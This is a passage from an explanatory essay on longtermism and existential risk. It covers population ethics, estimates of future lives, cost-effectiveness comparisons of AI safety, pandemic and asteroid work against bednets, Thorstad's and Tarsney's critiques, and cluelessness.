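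Views that fail to rank two futures only when their population sizes differ are harder to dismiss. Suppose the free civilisation has 1.1 trillion people at welfare level 8, while the tyranny has 1 trillion at level 2. On a critical-range view with a range from 0 to 10, the free civilisation is better because it scores higher at every critical level in the range. But someone who is neutral about adding even the most wonderful lives needs a range with no upper limit. At a critical level of 100, the free civilisation scores minus 101.2 trillion and the tyranny scores higher, at minus 98 trillion, so neither is better overall. Greaves and MacAskill set such views aside as well. Their argument works for limited neutrality, but a strict defender of neutrality could resist it whenever the better future is also slightly larger.

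### Whether the future will be good on balance

Even on the total view, extinction is a loss only if the lives it prevents would be good on the whole. Greaves and MacAskill assume that people will, on average, have lives of significantly positive welfare. This assumption needs defending, because if average welfare were negative, a larger future population would make the total worse.

Suppose that 99% of future lives have a welfare of 10 and the remaining 1% have a welfare of −500. The average is 4.9, so a larger population makes the world better. If we instead rate the worst lives at −1,000, the average falls to −0.1, and a larger population makes the world worse. Two people who agree about everything that will happen could therefore disagree about whether humanity's survival is good, because they weigh extreme suffering differently.

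People who hold *suffering-focused views* give special priority to reducing suffering. Some accept that happiness can outweigh suffering, but only in large amounts. Others think that no amount of happiness for one person can make up for another's agony. They often argue that someone in severe pain urgently needs help, while someone who is merely not enjoying herself doesn't. One commenter on *Puzzles for everyone* applies this kind of view to space settlement, which would probably create many miserable lives along with many more blissful ones, and finds the trade unacceptable. Chappell replies that he strongly disagrees with anyone who would regret a near-utopia because a small proportion of its people were very unhappy.

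Risk aversion can also count against survival. It strengthens the case for preventing extinction if extinction is the worst possible outcome, but some futures could be worse. Chappell notes that a risk-averse person might have to prefer the end of the world to a 1 in 10 million chance of dystopia, even if a utopia as good as the dystopia is bad were far more likely.

If the future will be bad on balance, preventing extinction is not good in expectation, at least in terms of welfare. But people with suffering-focused views can still be longtermists, and some work to prevent futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. Greaves and MacAskill allow for this position. If a long-lasting civilisation will exist either way, making its future less terrible is worthwhile, even if it would have been better for that civilisation never to exist.

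## How a large future makes existential risk a priority

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is clearly worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

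Parfit argues that the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war. Survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and their descendants could go on living for as long as the Earth remains habitable, while the larger war would leave no descendants. If we counted only deaths, the ranking would be reversed, because in a world of eight billion people the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger war kills 80 million more.

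### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about how most people would compare the gaps. They made the smaller catastrophe kill 80% of people instead of 99%, to make recovery more believable, and didn't say what caused it. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, the 80% catastrophe and extinction. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The table shows how many chose the last two.

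| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

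Parfit guessed correctly. Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and forget about the long term. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad in the zebra and sterility versions, which draw less attention to human deaths, although the sterility result in the US sample could be due to chance. The last version, which described a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression, had the largest effect. Among people who regard reducing existential risk as the most important cause, 86% chose the second gap without being given any description of the future.

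These answers suggest that many people would agree with Parfit if they expected a wonderful future. But participants in a separate US sample expected, on average, a future only slightly better than the present.

People also hesitate to put preventing extinction ahead of everything else. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of a US sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's highest priority. But when another US sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median participant in the first sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority.

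The researchers then tried to lower that threshold by first asking some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to become the top priority. The median threshold for human extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%, but these participants gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did. Their priorities don't seem to depend much on the probabilities they name.

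### Why Bostrom ranks safety above speed

Parfit's comparison leaves open how large the lost future would be. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered a very large one, in which people settle space. The "waste" of the title is the enormous number of happy lives that are lost with each year we take to develop the technology for this.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should care much more about developing technology safely than about developing it quickly. Suppose that a civilisation spread across space would last for a billion years with a steady population. Starting it a year late would lose a billionth of its total value. Raising the chance that it ever starts by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of that value, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. A utilitarian should therefore accept a very long delay for a small gain in safety. The same reasoning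 supports Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

The comparison assumes that waiting is safe. If each extra century on one planet added to the risk of extinction, some kinds of progress would be worth speeding up to reduce that risk.

The term *astronomical waste* has since changed in meaning. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on it, people who use the term to support longtermism typically mean the loss if humanity never spreads into space, or does so badly, rather than the loss from a delay.

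### How many future people to expect

About 100 billion people have lived so far, according to Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). Newberry estimated how many are still to come by multiplying how long civilisation might last by how many lives a region could support per century. Greaves and MacAskill use six of his scenarios. In three of them, conscious digital minds are possible and need much less space and energy than human bodies.

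| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Earth, with digital life | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Solar System | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
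| Milky Way | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>34</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> |

The largest scenarios dominate any average over these numbers. If the chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way is just 0.01%, that alone adds 10<sup>32</sup> expected lives, and the probabilities of the smaller scenarios hardly matter. Pessimism affects the average much less than optimism does. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number.

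Newberry arrives at about 10<sup>30</sup> expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill work with three lower figures, because they don't want their case to depend entirely on small chances of speculative futures:

- Their main estimate is 10<sup>24</sup>, which they think any reasonable estimate should reach.
- Their low estimate is 10<sup>18</sup>. A one-in-a-billion chance of the biological Solar System scenario would be enough to produce it.
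- Their restricted estimate is 10<sup>14</sup>, which gives no chance at all to digital minds or to settling space.

Even the restricted estimate is optimistic in that it assumes humanity survives for a million years, with ten billion people per century, and makes no deduction for the chance of earlier extinction.

### What $100 can achieve

Bednets, the near-future benchmark, save 0.025 lives per $100. To compare a project that reduces extinction risk with bednets, we multiply the reduction in risk per $100 by the expected number of future lives.

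Asteroids are the easiest case to quantify. The chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1 in 300 billion, which Thornley reports in *Summary* as the reduction in extinction risk from finding all the remaining asteroids of this size. The search would cost up to $1.2 billion.

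For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill start from a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the next century, an average of the two lower estimates in a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They assume that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would lower this risk by 1%, an absolute reduction of 1 in 2.2 million.

The estimate for AI is that there is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would avert 1% of that risk. The money would therefore lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 would lower the risk by one in a trillion. With 10<sup>14</sup> lives at stake, that is worth 100 lives.

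| Use of $100 | Lives, if 10<sup>24</sup> are expected | Lives, if 10<sup>18</sup> are expected | Lives, if 10<sup>14</sup> are expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Healthcare systems, against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-future lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

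On the main and low estimates, every far-future project is more cost-effective than bednets. On the restricted estimate, the pandemic project is slightly less cost-effective than bednets, and the asteroid search is about 800 times less. NASA's earlier asteroid survey, which cost $71 million by 2012, saved an estimated 0.05 lives per $100, more than bednets would have, but it has already found most of the large asteroids.

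Anyone who accepts only the restricted estimate therefore has to rely on AI, where the evidence is weakest. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence of how much AI safety work achieves. They call the 0.1% risk highly conservative, since expert judgements tend to range from 1% to 10%, but they estimated themselves that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes. They were also writing when only one major foundation focused on AI risk and spent less than $30 million a year on it. They say this neglect is crucial to their argument, because the first billion dollars should achieve more than the hundredth.

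Still, the AI figure has a lot of room for error. On the restricted estimate, the work would match bednets even if it were 4,000 times less effective than assumed, with $1 billion lowering the risk by only 1 in 400 million. A critic could argue that the money would do almost nothing or might do as much harm as good, and could also question whether 10<sup>14</sup> lives are at stake.

### How high the risk is

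In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He estimated the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, and the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000. He was most concerned about engineered pandemics and AI systems whose goals conflict with ours.

Other estimates vary widely. The median participant at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. Coleman and colleagues cite a more recent survey of 80 experts on extinction risk, whose median estimate for this century was 6%. Ordinary Americans gave a similar estimate of 5%, while the median in a Chinese sample was 15%.

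The experts' 6% doesn't directly contradict Ord's one in six, because his figure also covers catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent global tyranny. Experts who choose to study extinction may be more worried about it than other scientists. The public's answers probably depend on the question's wording. In an earlier study that Coleman and colleagues mention, only 3% of participants expected extinction within 100 years.

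We can estimate natural risks from how long humans and other species have survived. Humans have existed for over 200,000 years, which suggests that if we faced only natural risks, we would survive at least another 87,000 years on average. We have no such record for engineered viruses or superintelligence, so estimates of those risks depend on judgement.

### Why high risk can weaken the case

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high existential risk often makes prevention less urgent, because a civilisation in constant danger probably doesn't have much of a future to save.

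Suppose that each century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and that a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

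Now suppose that we reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks as they are. Our chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If we survive, we get *v* for this century and an expected *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the centuries after it, for a total of *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and removing this century's risk completely gains only one century's worth of value.

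Reducing a risk from 20% to 10% is probably harder than reducing it from 2% to 1%, so we might prefer to compare cuts of equal size in percentage points. A cut of one percentage point gains 0.01*v*/*r*, which shrinks as the risk rises, so this comparison weakens the case for people who think the risk is high. If the risk is one in six in every century, the gain is 0.06*v*, or 6% of the value of a single century.

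Reducing risk this century is worth far more if later centuries are much safer. Suppose the risk is one in six now but falls to 0.01% per century from the next century on. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000*v*, and the same one-point cut gains 100*v*, more than 1,600 times as much as if the risk stayed at one in six.

If the AI calculation assumes ten billion lives per century and a constant risk of one in six, $100 of AI work saves 0.06 lives instead of 100, which is only a little more than twice what bednets achieve. Someone who puts the total risk that high probably also thinks the risk from AI is well above 0.1%, which would raise her figure for AI work. But that would not be enough to support strong longtermism. Of the 6*v* at stake, one *v* belongs to this century and five to all later centuries, so preventing extinction would do only five times as much good in the far future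 as in the near future, whatever it cost. Strong longtermists say that the far-future benefits are many times larger.

Thorstad also considers what happens if future centuries are better than ours, perhaps because more people live in them. Such growth makes prevention enormously valuable only when the risk is already low. Suppose we cut a 20% risk by a tenth. The cut is worth 0.5*v* if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of that number, and 60.5*v* if it grows with the cube, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction. With a risk of 0.02% per century, the cut is worth 500*v*, 5 million *v* and 75 billion *v* in the same three cases.

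Protecting later centuries too helps less than one might expect. Reducing a 20% risk by a tenth in every century forever would gain five-ninths of *v*.

### Whether the danger will pass

Many people who worry about existential risk think the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. On this view, if humanity gets through this period, the risk will drop to a low level and stay there.

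Suppose that the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries with a risk of *r* in each, and that the risk afterwards is *r*<sub>l</sub>. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* then gains:

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> × *v*(1 − *r*<sub>l</sub>)/*r*<sub>l</sub>

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, and it is always less than *fv*. The second term is the increase in our chance of reaching safety times the value of a safe future. The table gives Thorstad's results for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

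| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

For a large future to make existential risk a priority, the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance every day this year. The first person should do a lot to protect herself, because she can expect a long life if she survives until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy the time she has. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction each century, it would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty centuries.

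So a longtermist who thinks the current risk is high needs a reason to expect it to fall soon and by a lot. Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen quickly or how it would make us so much safer. One part of Ord's idea is that nations will become more united and so care about the whole world's safety. But India and China each already have more than 15% of the world's population. If either started to care about everyone, it would have less than seven times as many people to protect, while the fall in risk from one in six to 0.01% is more than a thousandfold. This comparison may underrate cooperation, since a treaty that ended an arms race could remove a danger that no country could remove alone.

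In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, existential risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he points out that the model treats consumption as the source of risk. Engineered viruses and dangerous AI come from new technology, and safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer to let the others pay.

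Others expect space settlement to protect us, since no asteroid could destroy several planets at once. That would remove most of the natural risk, but Ord puts natural risk at only 1 in 10,000. A superintelligent system that had taken over the Earth could probably also defeat a colony on Mars. The distances between stars might offer real protection, because a threat would take years to cross them, but settling other star systems would take many millennia.

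Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. For people who expect superintelligence to bring either utopia or extinction, this is the most important argument. If they are right, the risk would not stay constant over the next few centuries. But their case for preventing extinction would then depend on predicting what superintelligence will do after we survive its arrival.

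Longtermists can argue for reducing extinction risk without being confident that the risk will later fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% after this century and a 90% chance that it will stay at one in six. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about 10*v*. With only a 1% chance that the risk falls, the cut is still worth 1.06*v*, almost 18 times as much as if we were certain that the risk would stay at one in six. Thorstad's objections give us reason to doubt the arguments for a safer future, but not to be nearly certain that those arguments are wrong. But the smaller the chance a longtermist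 relies on, the more open she is to the charge of fanaticism, which means letting tiny probabilities of enormous gains decide everything.

### How later risks and low birth rates shrink the future

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies similar reasoning to well-known calculations. Bostrom (2013) estimated that there would be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives if Earth supported a billion people at a time for the next billion years. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. This is correct only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. The risk in each century would have to be around two in a million for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century.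 People alive today can't achieve this alone, because every later generation would also have to keep the risk extremely low.

The same problem affects the restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> lives. Thorstad calculates that the estimate falls to about 10 trillion if the risk is 0.1% per century, 1 trillion if it is 1%, and 40 billion if it is 20%.

Another mistake, he argues, is to consider one risk as if there were no others. Saving humanity from a plague is worth less if something else would probably have killed everyone a few centuries later. On one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models, their $250 billion programme against pandemics costs between $18 and $50 for each year of life it saves. Thorstad assumes that the total extinction risk is 20% per century and that the programme only makes this century safer, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of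 1% per century, the cost is between $1,800 and $5,000, still far above the $100 or so that the best global health charities need to save a year of life.

Thorstad's third correction is to the population estimates. The scenarios in Newberry's table give the number of people a region could support, but Thorstad objects that the actual number will depend on how many children people choose to have. Women now have about 2.3 children on average worldwide, down from more than five in 1965, and most rich countries have long been below the level that keeps a population stable. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives at stake, the AI work would save about 0.03 lives per $100, hardly more than bednets.

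Some people expect groups with high fertility to make up a growing share of the population, or new technology to make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in the most fertile groups too, and that washing machines and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline so far. But the expected number of future people also depends on unlikely outcomes. If there is a 1% chance that ten billion people per century will live for a million years, that chance alone adds a trillion expected lives, more than 30 times the number that Geruso and Spears project.

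Population growth also matters if humanity settles space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that expands in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, spending $1 million to prevent extinction beats spending it on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would have little reason to move on until their new planet became crowded. If that takes a thousand years each time, the threshold falls to about 0.15%.

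Someone could program digital minds to value expansion, and their numbers might then come much closer than those of human settlers to what a region can support. Thorstad points out that longtermists who think it good to create such populations may have reason to put the safety of digital minds ahead of the welfare of future humans. He leaves readers to judge this implication.

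## Whether far-future effects can be foreseen and weighed

A doctor who saves a child's life today also changes the far future, because the child may have descendants for thousands of years. But she can't tell whether those descendants will make the world better or worse. Strong longtermism requires actions that improve the far future in expectation, given what people know when they act, and critics doubt we can find any.

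### Why effects might fade

Greaves and MacAskill call one version of this doubt the *washing-out hypothesis*. It holds that the expected difference between our options shrinks so quickly over time that near-future effects matter most. Suppose a project does 100 units of good in its first century, and its expected benefit halves in each later century. The total would never exceed 200 however long humanity lasts, and at least half of it would come in the first century. Population growth could offset this decline, but the number of people who benefit would have to double every century for each century to add another 100.

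In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney gives several reasons to expect the predictability of our effects to fade over time. Political and economic experts often forecast little better than chance, and their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. He knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Societies may also behave like the weather, where tiny differences in starting conditions lead to very different results.

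Tarsney thinks our problem is a lack of knowledge rather than power. Someone who knew the objective chance of every consequence could write a book of instructions for the world's key people, with enough new mathematical theorems to convince them to follow it, but nobody alive could write such a book.

### The reply from persistent states

Longtermists reply that some effects don't fade, because the world can settle into a persistent state. For an action to have lasting expected value in this way, four conditions must hold:

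1. The world could enter at least two different persistent states.
2. One of these states is much better than the other.
3. The world has not yet settled into either, but it might do so in the foreseeable future.
4. Something we can do now changes the probability that it ends up in the better one.

Extinction fits these conditions best, since humans would almost certainly not evolve a second time. Someone who prevents it only needs to expect that people will still exist in the year 5000 and that their lives will be good on the whole. She doesn't need to predict what they will believe or how they will live.

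Greaves and MacAskill also count humanity's survival as a persistent state, but survival would not be persistent if the risk of extinction stayed at one in six per century. Their other main example of a persistent state is control of civilisation by a superintelligent system.

They add that someone who can't find a good project today could pay for research to find one, or invest the money for later. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin set aside £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, to pay out partly after 100 years and fully after 200. By 1990 the Boston fund had grown to almost $5 million and the Philadelphia fund to $2.3 million. A critic who thinks the far future is beyond our influence therefore has to argue that no worthwhile project exists now and that none is likely to turn up. However, Franklin's funds show only that money can last two centuries. Whoever spends it will still have to predict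 what it will achieve.

### Whether history could have gone differently

A lasting change matters less if it would have happened anyway. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill assesses the long-term value of a change by multiplying three factors. *Significance* is how much better the change makes the world while it lasts, *persistence* is how long it lasts, and *contingency* is the share of that time the world would otherwise have spent without it.

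Suppose a reform is worth 10 units a year and lasts for 1,000 years. If nobody else would ever have introduced it, its contingency is 100% and introducing it is worth 10,000 units. If another country would have introduced it 50 years later and it would then have spread, its contingency is 5% and introducing it is worth only 500 units.

MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery. Its significance was enormous, and legal slavery has been gone from most of the world for over a century, although Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union later used forced labour on a huge scale. The disputed factor is contingency. MacAskill thinks abolition was not inevitable and depended heavily on a campaign begun by a small number of Quakers and other activists.

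Other writers give more weight to economic and social forces. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean colonies stopped serving its economic interests. If he was right, the campaigners mostly sped up an abolition that was already coming. Later historians replied that the sugar colonies were still very profitable when Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. In the 1830s, the government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its yearly spending. Other countries abolished slavery too, but this is weak evidence that it was bound to end, because Britain used its navy and treaties to press them to do so.

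Evidence from other events suggests that societies often return to their earlier course. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* reviews research on which historical events had lasting effects. Economists found that about half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, the most and least heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly in population, poverty or consumption. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. By contrast, the African slave trade may have lowered trust and incomes in the worst-hit regions to this day, and the introduction of the plough may have shaped the division of work between men and women. But some of these findings are controversial, and most of the events had near-future effects of comparable importance.

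The same is true of abolition, since ending the suffering of people who were already enslaved was reason enough to campaign for it. The bombed cities also provide little evidence about extinction, because they recovered only thanks to people elsewhere who survived to rebuild and resettle them, and extinction would leave no one to do this.

### Tarsney's model

Tarsney's model shows how long an effect must last for a longtermist option to be better than the alternative. A donor with $1 million can either pay for vitamin A supplements in poor countries or try to raise the chance that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years. The supplements would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. Tarsney sets the value of the supplements at 1, so the longtermist option is better if it is worth more than 1.

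Even if the donor succeeds, later events, good or bad, can cancel the difference she made. Suppose she saves humanity from a plague, but a war destroys it 5,000 years later. From then on, the world is as empty as if she had done nothing. Or suppose humanity would have died out without her, but another intelligent species would have evolved and built a similar civilisation. Her success makes no difference after that species arrives. Tarsney calls both kinds *exogenous nullifying events*. If they occur at a rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, this chance is 37% after 10,000 years and less than 1 in 20,000 after 100,000 years.

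The expected value of the donor's attempt is:

*p* × ∫ [*v*<sub>e</sub> + *v*<sub>s</sub>*n*(*t*)] e<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t*

The part in square brackets is the value of having a civilisation in year *t*. The model multiplies it by the chance that nothing has yet cancelled the donor's influence, adds up the results over all years, and then multiplies the total by her chance of making a difference in the first place. The calculation starts 1,000 years from now, so it leaves out any earlier benefits. Tarsney chose most of his inputs to make things hard for longtermism:

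- *p* is the increase in the chance of survival that $1 million buys. Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, the chance would rise by only one percentage point. The donor's money buys two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.
- *v*<sub>e</sub> is the value of civilisation on Earth, which he sets at six billion years of healthy life per year, or 600,000 units.
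- *v*<sub>s</sub> is the value of each settled star. He assumes 300 million people per star, which gives 30,000 units per year.
- *n*(*t*) is the number of stars that settlers have reached. They set out in 1,000 years and travel at a tenth of the speed of light.

He leaves *r* open because he thinks it is the most important input and the hardest to estimate. The table shows how the donor's attempt scores at different rates, with and without space settlement.

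| Cancelling events per year | Average wait for one | Score with space settlement | Score if people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If space is settled, longtermist action has the higher expected value when *r* is below about 0.000135, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years. Its expected value rises steeply as *r* falls further, because the settled region grows in three dimensions. The number of settled stars therefore rises with the cube of time, and an effect that lasts ten times as long can be worth 10,000 times as much.

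If people stay on Earth, the value per year is constant and the score is roughly *pv*<sub>e</sub>/*r*, or 0.000000012/*r*. Longtermism then comes out ahead only if cancelling events happen less than once every 83 million years. Tarsney thinks this is very demanding, since another intelligent species might well evolve on Earth sooner. But the result depends heavily on his pessimistic inputs. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and future civilisation produced 100 times as much value as today's, longtermism would come out ahead even with a cancelling event about every 170 years.

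Nobody knows which row of the table is right, so Tarsney averages over the possibilities. Suppose space settlement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and, if it does, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is 1 in a million or lower. That combination has a probability of one in a million, but it adds 47 units to the expected score, enough for longtermism to win easily. The case no longer depends on knowing *r*, but it does depend on a very unlikely success, since the chance that both assumptions hold and the donor's money makes the difference is about 1 in 50 quintillion.

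The model also gives longtermists a reason to focus on preventing extinction rather than reforming institutions or values. Tarsney expects cancelling events to be more common for reforms than for extinction, because later generations can undo a reform, or introduce it themselves if we fail to.

### Why few decisions may qualify

Most decisions don't involve an obvious persistent state. Thorstad accepts that far-future effects may have dominated a few decisions, but gives three reasons to expect this to be rare.

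The probability of a far-future effect may fall faster than its size grows. Suppose the possible effects of an action follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance of saving more than 50 lives is then less than one in a million, and the chance of saving billions is too small to affect the average. This conclusion depends on the shape of the curve, though, and someone who thinks an action has even a small chance of preventing extinction will reject the bell curve.

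Another reason is that possible good and bad effects may largely cancel out. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but even now it is hard to say whether the change was for the better. Thorstad borrows a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson for how much to trust a forecast in such cases. If we would expect an effect of zero before seeing the forecast, we should multiply the forecast by:

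*D* = 1/(1 + *σ*<sub>ε</sub><sup>2</sup>/*σ*<sub>U</sub><sup>2</sup>)

Here *σ*<sub>ε</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance of the forecast's error, and *σ*<sub>U</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance of the effects we thought possible beforehand. If the first is 99 times the second, *D* is 1%, and a forecast that a project will save a million lives should lead us to expect 10,000. A longtermist can answer that 1% of an astronomical number is still very large. But the forecast error may grow as the predicted effects become larger and more distant, which would shrink *D* further.

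Third, we may be unaware of our best options. There may be seventeen children somewhere whose treatment for blindness, on particular days, would greatly improve the next thousand years. But a donor can't choose to treat them if she doesn't know who they are. She has to choose among the charities she knows, and their far-future effects may be modest.

NASA's asteroid survey avoids all three problems. Extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and Congress knew what it was funding. Thorstad doubts that work on AI or engineered pandemics does as well, because the evidence is weaker and attempts to help can backfire. He points out that effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry safer. They lost their influence on its board in late 2023, and their money may have helped build the systems they feared.

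Greaves and MacAskill could accept much of this, since they apply their thesis only to a few important decisions. But the thesis would be harder to defend if the AI case failed too, because on their restricted estimate of future lives, the remaining asteroid work does much less good than distributing bednets.

### When we have no idea which option is better

Philosophers use the word *cluelessness* for our inability to tell which of two actions will have the better consequences overall. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Any of our actions could have a similar result, so Lenman doubts that we can judge what is right by consequences.

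In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Greaves replies that many such effects cancel out in expectation. If you help a stranger across the road, you delay a driver, who may then conceive a different child. That child could become a tyrant, but so could the child he would have conceived if you had walked on. You have no reason to think either outcome is more likely, so you can ignore both and help the stranger. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*.

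*Complex cluelessness* arises when we have real reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. Bednets save children's lives, which may increase the population. A larger population might produce more inventions, or it might strain a poor country's schools and farmland. Parents who expect their children to survive may also have fewer of them, so the population might not grow at all. These considerations are not symmetrical, so we have no reason to assume they cancel out.

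Some philosophers think that in such cases we should represent our beliefs with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one, and that one option is better than another only if it has higher expected value on every assignment in the set. Suppose a donor can spend $1 billion on an AI programme or on bednets, which would save 250,000 lives. On one assignment the programme lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and on another it raises the risk by 1 in a million because it speeds up dangerous research. With 10<sup>14</sup> lives at stake, the programme saves a billion lives in expectation on the first assignment and loses 100 million on the second. Neither option is better, because the programme has higher expected value than bednets only on the first assignment. This would still be true if the programme were also certain to save a million people this year.

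Mogensen takes this further in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He combines sets of probability assignments with a permissive rule that lets us choose any option unless some alternative does better on every assignment. He then compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Saving lives from malaria does far more good in the near future. But its far-future effects could be good or bad, and could be much larger than the near-term benefit, so the rule seems to allow a donor to choose Make-A-Wish.

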